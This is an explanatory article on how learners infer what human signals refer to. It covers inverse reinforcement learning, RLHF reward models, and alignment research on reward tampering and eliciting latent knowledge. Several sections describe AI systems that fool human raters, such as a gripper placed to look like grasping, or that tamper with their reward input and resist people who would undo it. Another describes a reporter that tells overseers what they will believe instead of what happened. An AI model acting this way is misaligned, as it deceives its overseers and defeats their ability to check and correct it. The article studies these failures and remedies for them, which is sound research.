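# Inferring what human signals refer to when learning human preferences

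## Signals, referents and how preferences are inferred from them

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do, instead of following a goal an engineer specified in advance. The evidence can be a spoken command, a gesture, a rating, a correction, or ordinary behaviour. Researchers turned to such evidence because goals are hard to write down. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out that people constantly reveal information about what they want. For example, a robot that finds shoes lined up by the front door can infer that somebody made the effort to line them up. To use such evidence, the system needs some idea of what in the world a person's words, gestures and clicks refer to. Inferring this is a separate problem, and a system can look very competent without having solved it.

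### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a kitchen robot is clearing plates off the counter next to a pan of oil on a lit burner, while the person it works for chops onions across the room. The robot's arm swings toward the stove, and the person says "stop". The arm takes a moment to slow down, and the person shouts "hot!" and points at a shelf where the oven gloves lie. A human helper would know without explanation to keep clear of the pan, and to fetch the gloves if they had to move it.

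Suppose the robot has months of microphone and camera recordings of evenings like this one, and a program learns to predict the person's signals from them. Its predictions could become quite accurate. "Stop" tends to come when the arm moves fast near the stove. "Hot!" tends to come after a hissing sound, and more often just after a "stop" than at other times. The person's arm goes up after "hot!" and rarely before it. The program can learn these patterns by counting. If the recordings hold 100 "stops" and "hot!" follows 40 of them within two seconds (invented numbers), the program predicts "hot!" with probability 0.4 after each new "stop", then refines this estimate using the hiss and the position of the arm.

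No part of this procedure has to represent temperature, burns or the pan. If someone replaced every "hot!" in the recordings with "blue!", the program would do exactly as well, because the counts would stay the same.

A **signal** is anything a person does that a learner uses as evidence of what the person wants. The **form** of the signals is their observable pattern: what they look or sound like, how often they occur and what they occur with. The **referent** is the thing, event or state of the world that the sender means by a signal. Researchers use **grounding** for both the link between a signal and its referent and the process of establishing that link.

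| Signal | Form | Referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | A short word in a level voice, when the arm moves fast near the stove | The movement of the robot's arm |
| "Hot!" | A loud word, after a hiss and often after "stop" | The pan of oil |
| Pointing | A raised arm, usually after "hot!" | The shelf, or more exactly the gloves on it |

The prediction program has learned a good deal of the middle column and nothing of the right-hand one. Pointing illustrates this gap. *Fifteen ways of looking at a pointing gesture* (Cooperrider, 2020) starts from a plain description of a pointing gesture as a movement that one person makes to direct another's attention. A camera can record the angle of the arm to within a degree, but the line of the arm runs through the gloves, the shelf, the wall and whatever lies behind the wall. The angle alone does not determine where along that line the other person should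 look.

The word "grounding" comes from the study of the mind. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything, except to the people who read them, in a system that combines them purely according to their shapes. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to more characters and never to the things they refer to. In a later blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad briefly defines grounding as a connection between words and their referents.

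Studying that connection does not require a position on what minds are. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats it as a practical learning problem. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, alongside a short text in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia alone is almost useless. With the short text, it becomes a source of facts about the world, although the amount of information in it, measured as entropy, has not changed.

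Armstrong also writes this down formally. Let F_W be the features of the world and F_A the vocabulary of some agent A. A's grounding is then a map

g_A : F_W → F_A

that takes features of the world to A's terms for them. A reader who knows g_A can turn A's sentences back into claims about the world. In the kitchen, g takes a pan of oil at 200 degrees to the word "hot!". The robot's recordings are full of the outputs of this map, and the robot needs the map itself.

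### Where the difference starts to matter

The missing link does no harm as long as the robot only predicts. A better program would track the pan, its temperature and its distance from the robot's arm, but on a typical evening the counting program might forecast the next "hot!" equally well. If the household uses the forecasts only for something small, such as turning the radio down just before the shouting starts, either program will do.

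Suppose a person in a kitchen shouts "hot!" because a pan of hot oil is on a lit burner, and somebody gives a robot the goal of making the shouting stop. This is a natural goal, since the shouting usually means that something is going wrong. The robot could take the pan off the heat, or it could steer the person out of the room and close the door. Either way, the microphone in the kitchen picks up no "hot!". If the robot's score depends on the number of shouts, the two plans tie, and something incidental decides between them, perhaps which takes fewer seconds. If the score depends on whether a pan of hot oil is on a lit burner, only taking the pan off the heat does well, because steering the person out leaves the pan on the burner with nobody there to watch it.

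The robot could not have learned about this problem from the recordings. The person was in the kitchen on every recorded evening, so "there is a dangerous pan" and "there is a dangerous pan and someone who will shout about it" were true at the same moments. A robot that acts can bring about situations that no recording contains, such as a hot pan in an empty kitchen, where only the first description is true. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* has a similar case, in which a system that learns about strawberries from a person's button presses could make a plastic fake or press the button itself.

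The damage a misreading does depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can only slide pans around can't get the person out of the room, so it might misread "hot!" for years without anyone noticing. The same misreading becomes dangerous when the robot gets an arm strong enough to move people, or control of the door locks.

### From signals to a reward function

To choose between plans, the robot usually needs a **reward function**, which gives each state or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. Jeon and colleagues define it over trajectories, which are courses of behaviour from start to finish. A reward function for the kitchen might give +5 to taking the pan off the heat, 0 to carrying on with the plates at a safe distance and −50 to shutting the person out. The person doesn't have a list of these numbers to give the robot, so the robot has to infer them.

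In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well on it. **Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL), introduced by Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell use Markov decision processes, models made up of a set of states, the actions available in each state and the probabilities of where each action leads. The learner looks for reward functions under which the observed behaviour is the best available.

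Suppose the person always walks a few extra steps across the room for the gloves before lifting the pan. Under a reward function that only penalises walking, this detour is a mistake, so the learner discards that function. The learner keeps a function that also heavily penalises touching hot metal with bare hands, because the detour is optimal under it. Usually many functions fit the behaviour, and Ng and Russell suggest picking the one that separates it most sharply from the alternatives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that the name IRL has since come to cover a whole family of methods as well as the original problem.

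### The noisy-choice rule

Someone who fetches the gloves on forty evenings and forgets them on one has not changed their mind about burns. To make room for slips of this kind, most later work replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with a softer one. The person chooses among some options, and better options are more likely:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options turns it into a probability. The number β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 they pick at random. As β grows they pick the best option more consistently, and in the limit they always pick it, which is the optimal behaviour that Ng and Russell assumed. Jeon and colleagues call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, and note that psychologists and economists use the same model of choice.

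Any such assumption about how likely a person is to send each signal, given what they want and believe, is a **signal model**. It lets the learner reason backwards from the signal to the reward using Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) built a version of IRL on this basis. Their method combines prior knowledge with evidence from a person's actions to assign a probability to every candidate reward function, whereas earlier methods produced a single reward function.

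A small calculation shows what β does. When the robot's arm nears the stove, the person can say "stop", which halts the arm, or stay quiet, which lets it continue. The robot considers two reward functions. Under "careful", halting is worth +1 and continuing is worth −1. Under "hurried", halting is worth 0 and continuing is worth +1, because the person mainly wants the plates cleared. The robot initially assigns each reward function a probability of 1/2, and then the person says "stop".

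| β | P("stop") if careful | P("stop") if hurried | Robot's belief in "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

So β also sets how much the robot learns from a single signal. It learns nothing from a person who chooses at random, while a single word from a reliable person leaves it almost certain of the answer.

The rule covers much more than speech. Jeon and colleagues apply it to switching a robot off. The person can press the switch or leave it alone, and a press is evidence that they would rather have the robot stand still than finish what it was doing. The rule is still in use, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which treats demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections all as choices of this kind.

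In each of these cases the learner already has a link from the signal to some behaviour of the robot, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function. The link for "stop" was easy to supply because the word halts the arm in the example. "Hot!" has no such effect, so the robot needs some idea of what the shout refers to before it can put it into the formula.

### Reward models and RLHF

When the person has exactly two options, the noisy-choice rule takes a simpler form. With β set to 1, the probability that the person prefers option A to option B is

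P(A over B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It suits a very common way of collecting preferences, which is to show someone two things and ask which is better. The kitchen robot's owner could watch two clips of the robot clearing the counter and pick the better one. For language models, the two things are usually answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice.

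A **reward model** is a network that developers train on such data to predict how people would rate an output, so that its scores can be used in place of their judgement in further training. Training lowers the penalty −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one), averaged over the dataset. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response is ahead by 2 points and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2 points, so training pushes the scores toward the order that people chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the penalty. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

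In practice the network is a language model with a small addition. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of human comparisons, takes the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and adds a layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of a response into one number.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) trains a system to score well on a reward model of this kind. Lambert's textbook, revised in September 2026, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Later systems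 followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step. By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Leading models go through many rounds of it. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

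A rater's click on one of two answers is a signal, like the shout in the kitchen. Its form is the record of the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater picked. Its referent is whatever the rater meant to approve of, perhaps the answer's correctness or its kindness. The reward model learns from the record, as the prediction program in the kitchen did.

### The order of the work

Getting from the form of a signal to its referent takes several steps, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

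1. Choose the candidates. Between the hot pan and the sound on the recording come the person's sight of the pan and their judgement that the robot is too close, and "hot!" could be about any of these.
2. Find out how far the form of the signals, without any other help, narrows the candidates down.
3. Let the learner act and watch how the person responds, so that it can pick up the meaning of signals that nobody has labelled for it.
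4. Write a signal model for each kind of signal, since people do not produce a shout, a rating and a correction in the same way.
5. Ask why the person chose this signal over the others available, such as "hot!" when they could have repeated "stop".
6. Separate what the person wants from what they believe and get wrong. People also shout about pans that have gone cold.
7. Match the person's concepts to the learner's. What a cook counts as hot may correspond to no single reading on the robot's sensors.
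8. Test whether the trained system follows the pan or the shouting.

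## Choosing which link in the causal chain is the referent

When a person is shown a strawberry, they see it, decide what it is, and press a button. A machine that learns from the button presses has to choose which link in this causal chain they refer to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, built an example around this choice in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*.

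### From the strawberry to the button

The machine's task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. Two people teach it what counts. A presenter picks objects, some of them strawberries, and puts them on the pedestal. A labeller watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Later the machine will supply objects of its own. The causes of a press form a chain:

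strawberry farm → strawberry → presenter carries it over → strawberry on the pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller judges it a strawberry → labeller presses the button

Links nearer the farm are **upstream** and links nearer the button are **downstream**. Both people mean the strawberry on the pedestal. Everything downstream of it is the means by which they point to it, the "finger" in the title.

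A machine that aims at a downstream link can succeed without a real strawberry, by using a plastic fake or pressing the button itself. Adding a third person to override the button when the strawberry is fake doesn't remove the problem, because the machine can model and fool that person too.

The webcam creates a similar choice on the machine's side. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) points out that the machine receives only pixels, and that if its goal were about pixels, it could put a picture in front of its own webcam. Its goal needs to be about whatever causes the pixels. This problem arises even when it is clear what counts as a strawberry. *Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) assumes that people's sense of the word is good enough as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them, but a machine that searches for ways to make the labeller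 press the button comes close to deliberately trying to fool the labeller.

### Why the downstream reading fits the labels best

The strawberry affects the label only by way of the labeller. If she believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal, she presses, whatever is really there. So a learner that knows her belief gains nothing more, for predicting the label, from knowing about the fruit. The reverse isn't true, since she can be wrong about the fruit. Information theory has a general result for chains of this kind, the data processing inequality. If X is the object, B the labeller's belief and L the label, and X affects L only through B, then

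I(X; L) ≤ I(B; L)

where I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The later link is always at least as informative about the label as the earlier one.

The labeller's mistakes turn "at least as informative" into "more informative". Suppose the two people run 1,000 trials, and in 10 of them plastic fruit fools the labeller into pressing. Compare two hypotheses about what the label means. Under "strawberry, with 1% label noise", the label matches the presence of a real strawberry 99% of the time. Under "the person believes it is a strawberry, with 0.1% noise", the label matches her belief 99.9% of the time, and a good model of her eyesight predicts all ten mistakes. The log-likelihood of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labels that actually came, so a score closer to zero is better:

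- Strawberry: 10 × ln 0.01 + 990 × ln 0.99 ≈ −56.0
- Belief: 1,000 × ln 0.999 ≈ −1.0

The belief hypothesis leads by 55 nats (natural-log units), or about 79 bits (55 / ln 2). Learners usually also penalize complexity, halving a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit. The belief hypothesis therefore remains more probable unless it is at least 79 bits more complex than the strawberry hypothesis.

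A lead of 79 bits is about ten characters of plain text, which is too short for a theory of human eyesight and judgement. A learner that started from nothing would therefore keep the strawberry as the referent. But a learner that already models people for other purposes only needs to add a pointer to that model, which could easily take fewer than 79 bits. The lead also grows with the data. With 10,000 trials and the same rate of mistakes, it would be about 790 bits, so it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty for complexity.

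The same reasoning moves the learner further down the causal chain. In Yudkowsky's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The peel on the control-room floor explains that press better than the fruit or her beliefs do. If one label in 1,000 is a slip of this kind, a single slip lowers the belief hypothesis's log score from −1.0 to about −7.9 nats, while "whatever pushes the button" can stay at −1.0, a difference of about 10 bits.

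Even careful labelling can leave the referent ambiguous. If no fake ever fools the labeller and she never makes a mistake, all three hypotheses predict the same labels. A learner that prefers simpler hypotheses might then settle on the strawberry, but the users would have no evidence that it had.

### When the problem appears

A learner that has no model of people can't use the belief hypothesis. It treats ten strange labels as noise and learns about strawberries as intended. Its users test it and find that it fetches strawberries. Later it learns how people see and judge things, perhaps for an unrelated task, and can then use the belief hypothesis, which explains the old labels better.

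The change can be gradual. If the learner's model of the labeller predicts five of her ten mistakes, the belief hypothesis with 0.5% noise scores about −31.5 and leads by about 35 bits. Arbital treats the late onset as a possible "context disaster", a failure that is not visible during development and appears when the system enters new conditions. Here the new condition is a change in the learner's own understanding, so the early tests could all have been sound.

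A system can also reach a downstream link without understanding anybody. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

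The rater preferred clips that looked like grasping, and training strengthened the movements that produced them. The robot did not need to know that a rater could be fooled. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This made raters' beliefs about the grasp more accurate, but it did not change what the learner took their preferences to refer to. The same problem can arise in other settings where raters see only part of the outcome.

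### What examples leave out

More knowledge of the world would not necessarily solve this. Suppose a machine first builds a rich model of the world from unlabelled observations, then looks for what a handful of human-chosen examples have in common, and then tries to bring about more of it. The rich model would help with crude errors, such as treating the pedestal as part of the strawberry. But all the examples also have in common that a person chose them. If the model includes people, it includes this explanation too, and the explanation is true. The same explanation also covers anything that could trick or persuade a person into choosing it.

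People who follow a pointing finger ask what the other person could be trying to show them, and at what level of description. Somebody holding up a strawberry probably means the fruit rather than its molecules or the shop it came from. The machine has no rule for inferring what a person meant from the fact that they chose to show it something. Its knowledge of people lets it interpret a labeller's button press as referring to something further down the causal chain, but it needs the same knowledge to reject that interpretation. It has to use its model of the labeller to interpret the button press, and examples alone don't ensure that it does.

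### Distal and proximal reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity even when nobody doubts what is good. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and an agent receives the result as its reward.

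The agent can read its past rewards as being about the number on the box (the distal reading) or the number that arrives in the computer (the proximal reading). The two numbers have always been equal. Suppose the agent holds a card with "1" on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The reward that arrives is 1, as expected on the proximal reading. An agent that concludes the proximal reading is right will want to keep the card there and stop anyone from taking it away.

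Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make the general case. An agent that gets a large reward may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the value of information and plans accordingly.
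3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the distal reading.
4. Testing the two readings costs little, whichever is right.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, whatever no theoretical argument rules out is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, such as the people guarding the camera, at any game that it is possible to win.

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a general-audience article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. That conclusion depends heavily on the last two assumptions, but the ambiguity itself depends mainly on the third. If designers could build in a strong preference for the distal reading, the agent would have much less reason to reach for the card.

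The best-known reply, the Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes an earlier step. It argues that trained agents don't in general pursue reward, and that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Someone who enjoys pizza will seek out pizza again, without necessarily forming any goal about the reward circuitry in their brain. The essay allows that if the person was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" when the reward came, that thought gets stronger too, and with enough repetition they may come to care about reward itself. A note from September 2023 limits the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world.

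This reply is strongest for agents that never represent where their reward comes from. It is weaker for an agent that refines its idea of success from the rewards it receives and then plans for success, because that agent will behave like a reward-seeker whatever its deeper motive. It doesn't help with the reward model used in RLHF. That model is designed to predict ratings, so it starts at the downstream end of the causal chain, whether or not the language model trained on its scores ever represents reward.

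In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study the conditions under which an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, meaning that tampering would help it achieve its objective. Whether an agent has this goal depends partly on how it is designed.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Questions and answers also have a chain of causes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building where an AI system protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera would show. People can't follow the more complicated plans, but they can watch the predicted video. However, the video may look fine even if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

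The predictor's internal computation must in some sense represent that the camera would be showing a fake scene, or the predictor couldn't have predicted the video. So Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second part that reads this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. This training could produce two very different reporters.

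The **direct translator** finds the relevant facts in the predictor's computation and puts them in human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the room" or "in a robber's pack". The **human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator agree on simple cases, because people who understand what happened have true beliefs about it. Training on answers alone therefore can't distinguish the two, even if every training answer is correct. If people make a mistake in the training answers, the simulator fits better because it copies the mistake, just as the belief hypothesis fits the labels better when plastic fools the labeller. The two give different answers when the system finds a plan that makes people believe the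 diamond is safe when it is gone, since the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

The two reporters do differ in how they compute their answers, and much of the report is about ways to exploit this difference. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance of solving the problem in the worst case, meaning for any system that training might produce. Experiments on real networks test an easier case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), for example, found that simple readouts of a model's internal activity usually recovered the correct answer even when researchers had trained the model to answer wrongly.

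### Staying close to approved examples

The most cautious remedy, which Arbital calls conservatism, limits the machine to plans that resemble the approved ones. If the presenter bought every strawberry at one supermarket, the machine buys the same brand at the same supermarket. It doesn't need to decide between "strawberry" and "the labeller believes it is a strawberry", because both descriptions fit what it buys. A conservative kitchen robot would take the pan off the heat, as it has seen people do, and would never steer the cook out of the room.

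Resemblance has to be measured, though, and the measure can bring the old problem back. On a webcam, a good plastic strawberry looks very much like a real one. A better comparison would look at how the object came to be there. In Christiano and colleagues' version of this, they would ask an AI system where a newly assembled object came from, without expecting it to say whether the object is "really" a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. The plastic one has a different history. But the system has to report that history honestly, which is the SmartVault problem again.

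Mistaken approvals are a further weakness. The ten plastic fruits that fooled the labeller are in the approved set, so a conservative machine may regard more plastic as safe. Conservatism also gives up much of the point of having a capable machine, which is that it might find a better plan than any people have shown it. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all the related approaches they discuss, including imitation learning, in which the system copies what people do, and quantilization, in which it picks at random among the better actions from some trusted range instead of picking the best one.

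### Forbidding downstream explanations

Another remedy lets the learner model the labeller but bars it from defining the goal in terms of her. The learner has to find a simple relation between the object on the pedestal and the label that does not pass through anyone's beliefs or the force on the button. Arbital describes this as a reasonable thing to try with current methods, then explains how it could fail.

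Even if the learner may use only physical properties of the object on the pedestal, the labeller's psychology can still shape the concept it learns. The learner could settle on "red, pitted with seeds, and glossy enough under these lamps to pass for a strawberry at two metres". Each item in this description is physical, but the whole description fits whatever would fool the labeller, and it predicts the labels better than "strawberry" does. Arbital suggests countermeasures such as capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the learner has it about right, or checking the concept for properties that belong with the labeller. All of these require some ability to inspect the learner's causal model, which is hard with a large neural network.

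The SmartVault report tests a similar rule. The predictor computes the video last, so training could penalise a reporter for relying on late results. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the video because its answer depends on what people will see.

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to their own rule. A skilled robber, who will steal the diamond only if the theft can go undetected, first rigs the camera so that viewers will never notice anything. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the robber takes it, even though in the world the belief forms later. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will think so, and in this case it would finish before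 the honest reporter.

A later proposal did no better in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator bases its answers on the video alone, so this reward might favour the translator. But a dishonest reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, then answer from that story.

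These worst-case arguments give reason to doubt that a rule against anything "downstream" would be easy to write. They don't show that the penalties would fail on the systems people actually build.

### Asking the person

The machine could also ask the labeller whether they meant a strawberry or anything they would take for one, which Arbital calls ambiguity identification. Whether this works depends on how the machine asks. The obvious experiment would be to make a plastic strawberry and see whether the button goes down. The table compares this experiment with describing the plastic strawberry to the labeller beforehand.

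| Case | "Strawberry" predicts | "Belief" predicts | "Button" predicts | If the machine does it | If the machine describes it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real strawberry | Press | Press | Press | Press | "Yes, that's what I want" |
| Plastic that fools the labeller | No press | Press | Press | Press | "No" |
| The machine presses the button over an empty pedestal | No press | No press | Press | Press | "No" |

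Every experiment that separates the hypotheses supports the one further downstream, because the hypotheses make different predictions only when something breaks the usual link between the strawberry and the button. Whatever breaks that link also determines what the button does, so the experiment interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry the answer.

A description does not interfere with that channel. If the machine's description is "I would make this out of plastic, and you wouldn't be able to tell", the labeller isn't fooled. She learns that the object would be plastic, which she couldn't tell by looking at the finished object, and she can say that it isn't what she wants.

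Part of the experiment's fault also lies in how the machine scores the result. The table treats each hypothesis as a prediction of presses, but under the noisy-choice rule, a press is evidence because a person chose it. If the machine pushed the button itself, the button would go down whatever the person wanted. The press would be equally likely under every reward function, so the machine should learn nothing from it. A fooled labeller did choose to press, but under a false belief, and a signal model that includes her beliefs can allow for this. The experiments therefore wouldn't mislead a learner with a good signal model, but it would still have to ask what she meant, because it couldn't learn that from them.

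Asking also has weak points. The person's "yes" or "no" is itself a signal at the end of a causal chain. A machine that aims for descriptions that the person approves could leave out the word "plastic". Asking works only if the description contains whatever would change the person's mind, so it needs something like the direct translator. It also assumes that the person has a concept for what the machine is describing.

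### Whether language-model assistants ask

Language-model assistants can already ask their users questions in plain words, but they often don't. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models ambiguous questions in several settings. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, the models often recognised that it was. When they simply had to respond, they overwhelmingly answered directly. Retrieved documents made answering easier and the models even less likely to ask. At least for questions like these, much of the problem arises after the model has noticed the ambiguity.

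Agents that carry out longer tasks vary a great deal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each of them through 100 sessions of office-style tasks with missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
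| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through the actions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, they had on average already taken about half of their actions, so an answer could come too late to prevent harm from a wrong guess. Newer models have since replaced these, and the rates may be different now. The tasks also lack particular pieces of information, such as a goal, a constraint or an input. A gap like that is easier to notice than an ambiguity in a request that looks complete, such as one where "strawberry" could mean "whatever you take for a strawberry".

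Counting questions is a crude measure, because an assistant that asks about everything would get a perfect score. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for judging single questions rather than the whole policy of deciding whether to ask, what to ask, how to use the reply and when to stop.

*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, counts an agent as asking only if it explicitly requests information, scope or permission from the user. Doubts in its private reasoning don't count, and neither does stopping without a result. To estimate how much asking would help, the benchmark replaces the results of each run that contains a request with the same model's results on the fully specified task. This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent makes full use of it, so the estimate is probably generous. The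 estimate also leaves out any violation the agent committed before it asked.

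## How much the form of signals can reveal by itself

The philosopher W. V. Quine considered a linguist who has just arrived among people whose language nobody has translated. The linguist shares no language with them, so can't ask what they mean and can only watch and listen. Quine asked how much the linguist could learn that way. A learner that has only recordings of signals is worse off, because it can't see what is happening when people produce them.

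### Gavagai

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The natural translation is "rabbit". But the speaker could have meant "food", "let's go hunting" or "there will be a storm tonight", if people there take rabbits as a sign of bad weather. Quine added stranger candidates, such as "an undetached part of a rabbit".

The linguist can rule out ordinary alternative translations by observing more, for example by checking whether anybody says "gavagai" under a dark sky when no rabbit is around. No such test can rule out "undetached rabbit part", because one is present exactly when a rabbit is. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, since someone who asks for a gavagai gets a whole rabbit under either translation. Ambiguity is harmful when two readings fit every observation so far but lead to different actions, like "there is a dangerous pan" and "there is a dangerous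 pan and someone who will shout about it".

Armstrong describes an intermediate case. Suppose the speaker has only seen white rabbits. "Gavagai" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" while the speaker believes all rabbits are white. Either way, the speaker behaves the same until a brown rabbit appears. Even then, the speaker's reaction may reflect a fresh decision about how to extend the word, rather than what it meant before.

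### An octopus on the cable

Quine's linguist can see the rabbit as well as hear the word. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system that gets only the words can't learn what they mean. According to the summary of their argument in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), language models train on form alone, meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and that relation can't be learned from form.

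In their best-known thought experiment, a deep-sea octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people on land. The question is whether it could learn to take over one speaker's part without ever having seen life on land. Suppose it has heard thousands of pleasantries and can answer them passably. Then one of the speakers reports that a pan of oil has caught fire and asks whether to use water or a lid. Nothing in the octopus's life helps it choose, so unless the two people have discussed such fires before, it can only go by which words tend to follow which.

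The argument is weaker if they have discussed such fires before. People mostly try to say true things, so their talk contains indirect evidence about the world, and an octopus that observed enough of it might correctly answer "a lid". Bender and Koller considered a cleaner version, in which a learner sees the source code of many programs but never what the programs do. Some of that code is unit tests, which programmers write to check their other code. A test might set x = 3 and then assert that x == 3. Programmers usually write assertions that hold, so a learner that sees enough such tests could work out what "x = 3" does.

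### What an ideal learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much such hints could teach an ideal learner. In their model, an expression has a value in each context, and the learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more information than any real collection of text provides. After a finite number of checks on an expression, the learner must produce a representation of it. A second program, which can't make any checks, must then use two representations and a context to determine, without ever making a mistake, whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

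The paper's first theorem is a positive result for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, such as arithmetic without variables. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and represents the expression by that string's position in the order. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", so they get the same number. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

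But the learner ends up only with expressions sorted into groups of equal value. Nothing connects the group containing "4" to four of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of picking out things in the real world, a system without grounding can't have it. Their theorems are about whether such a system can copy the relations between meanings.

The second theorem is a negative result about languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. The example is a family of programs containing a function, leq(), that returns whether n < M. The number n is written in the program, while M has a fixed secret value, which may be infinite. The learner has to determine when leq() has the same value as True.

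Suppose M is infinite, and the learner asks about various values of n up to 1,000. The answer is "equal" every time. The answers would be the same if M were 1,001, so the learner writes down the same representation in both cases. But at n = 5,000, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the representation must be wrong in at least one of them. The same argument works for any finite number of questions.

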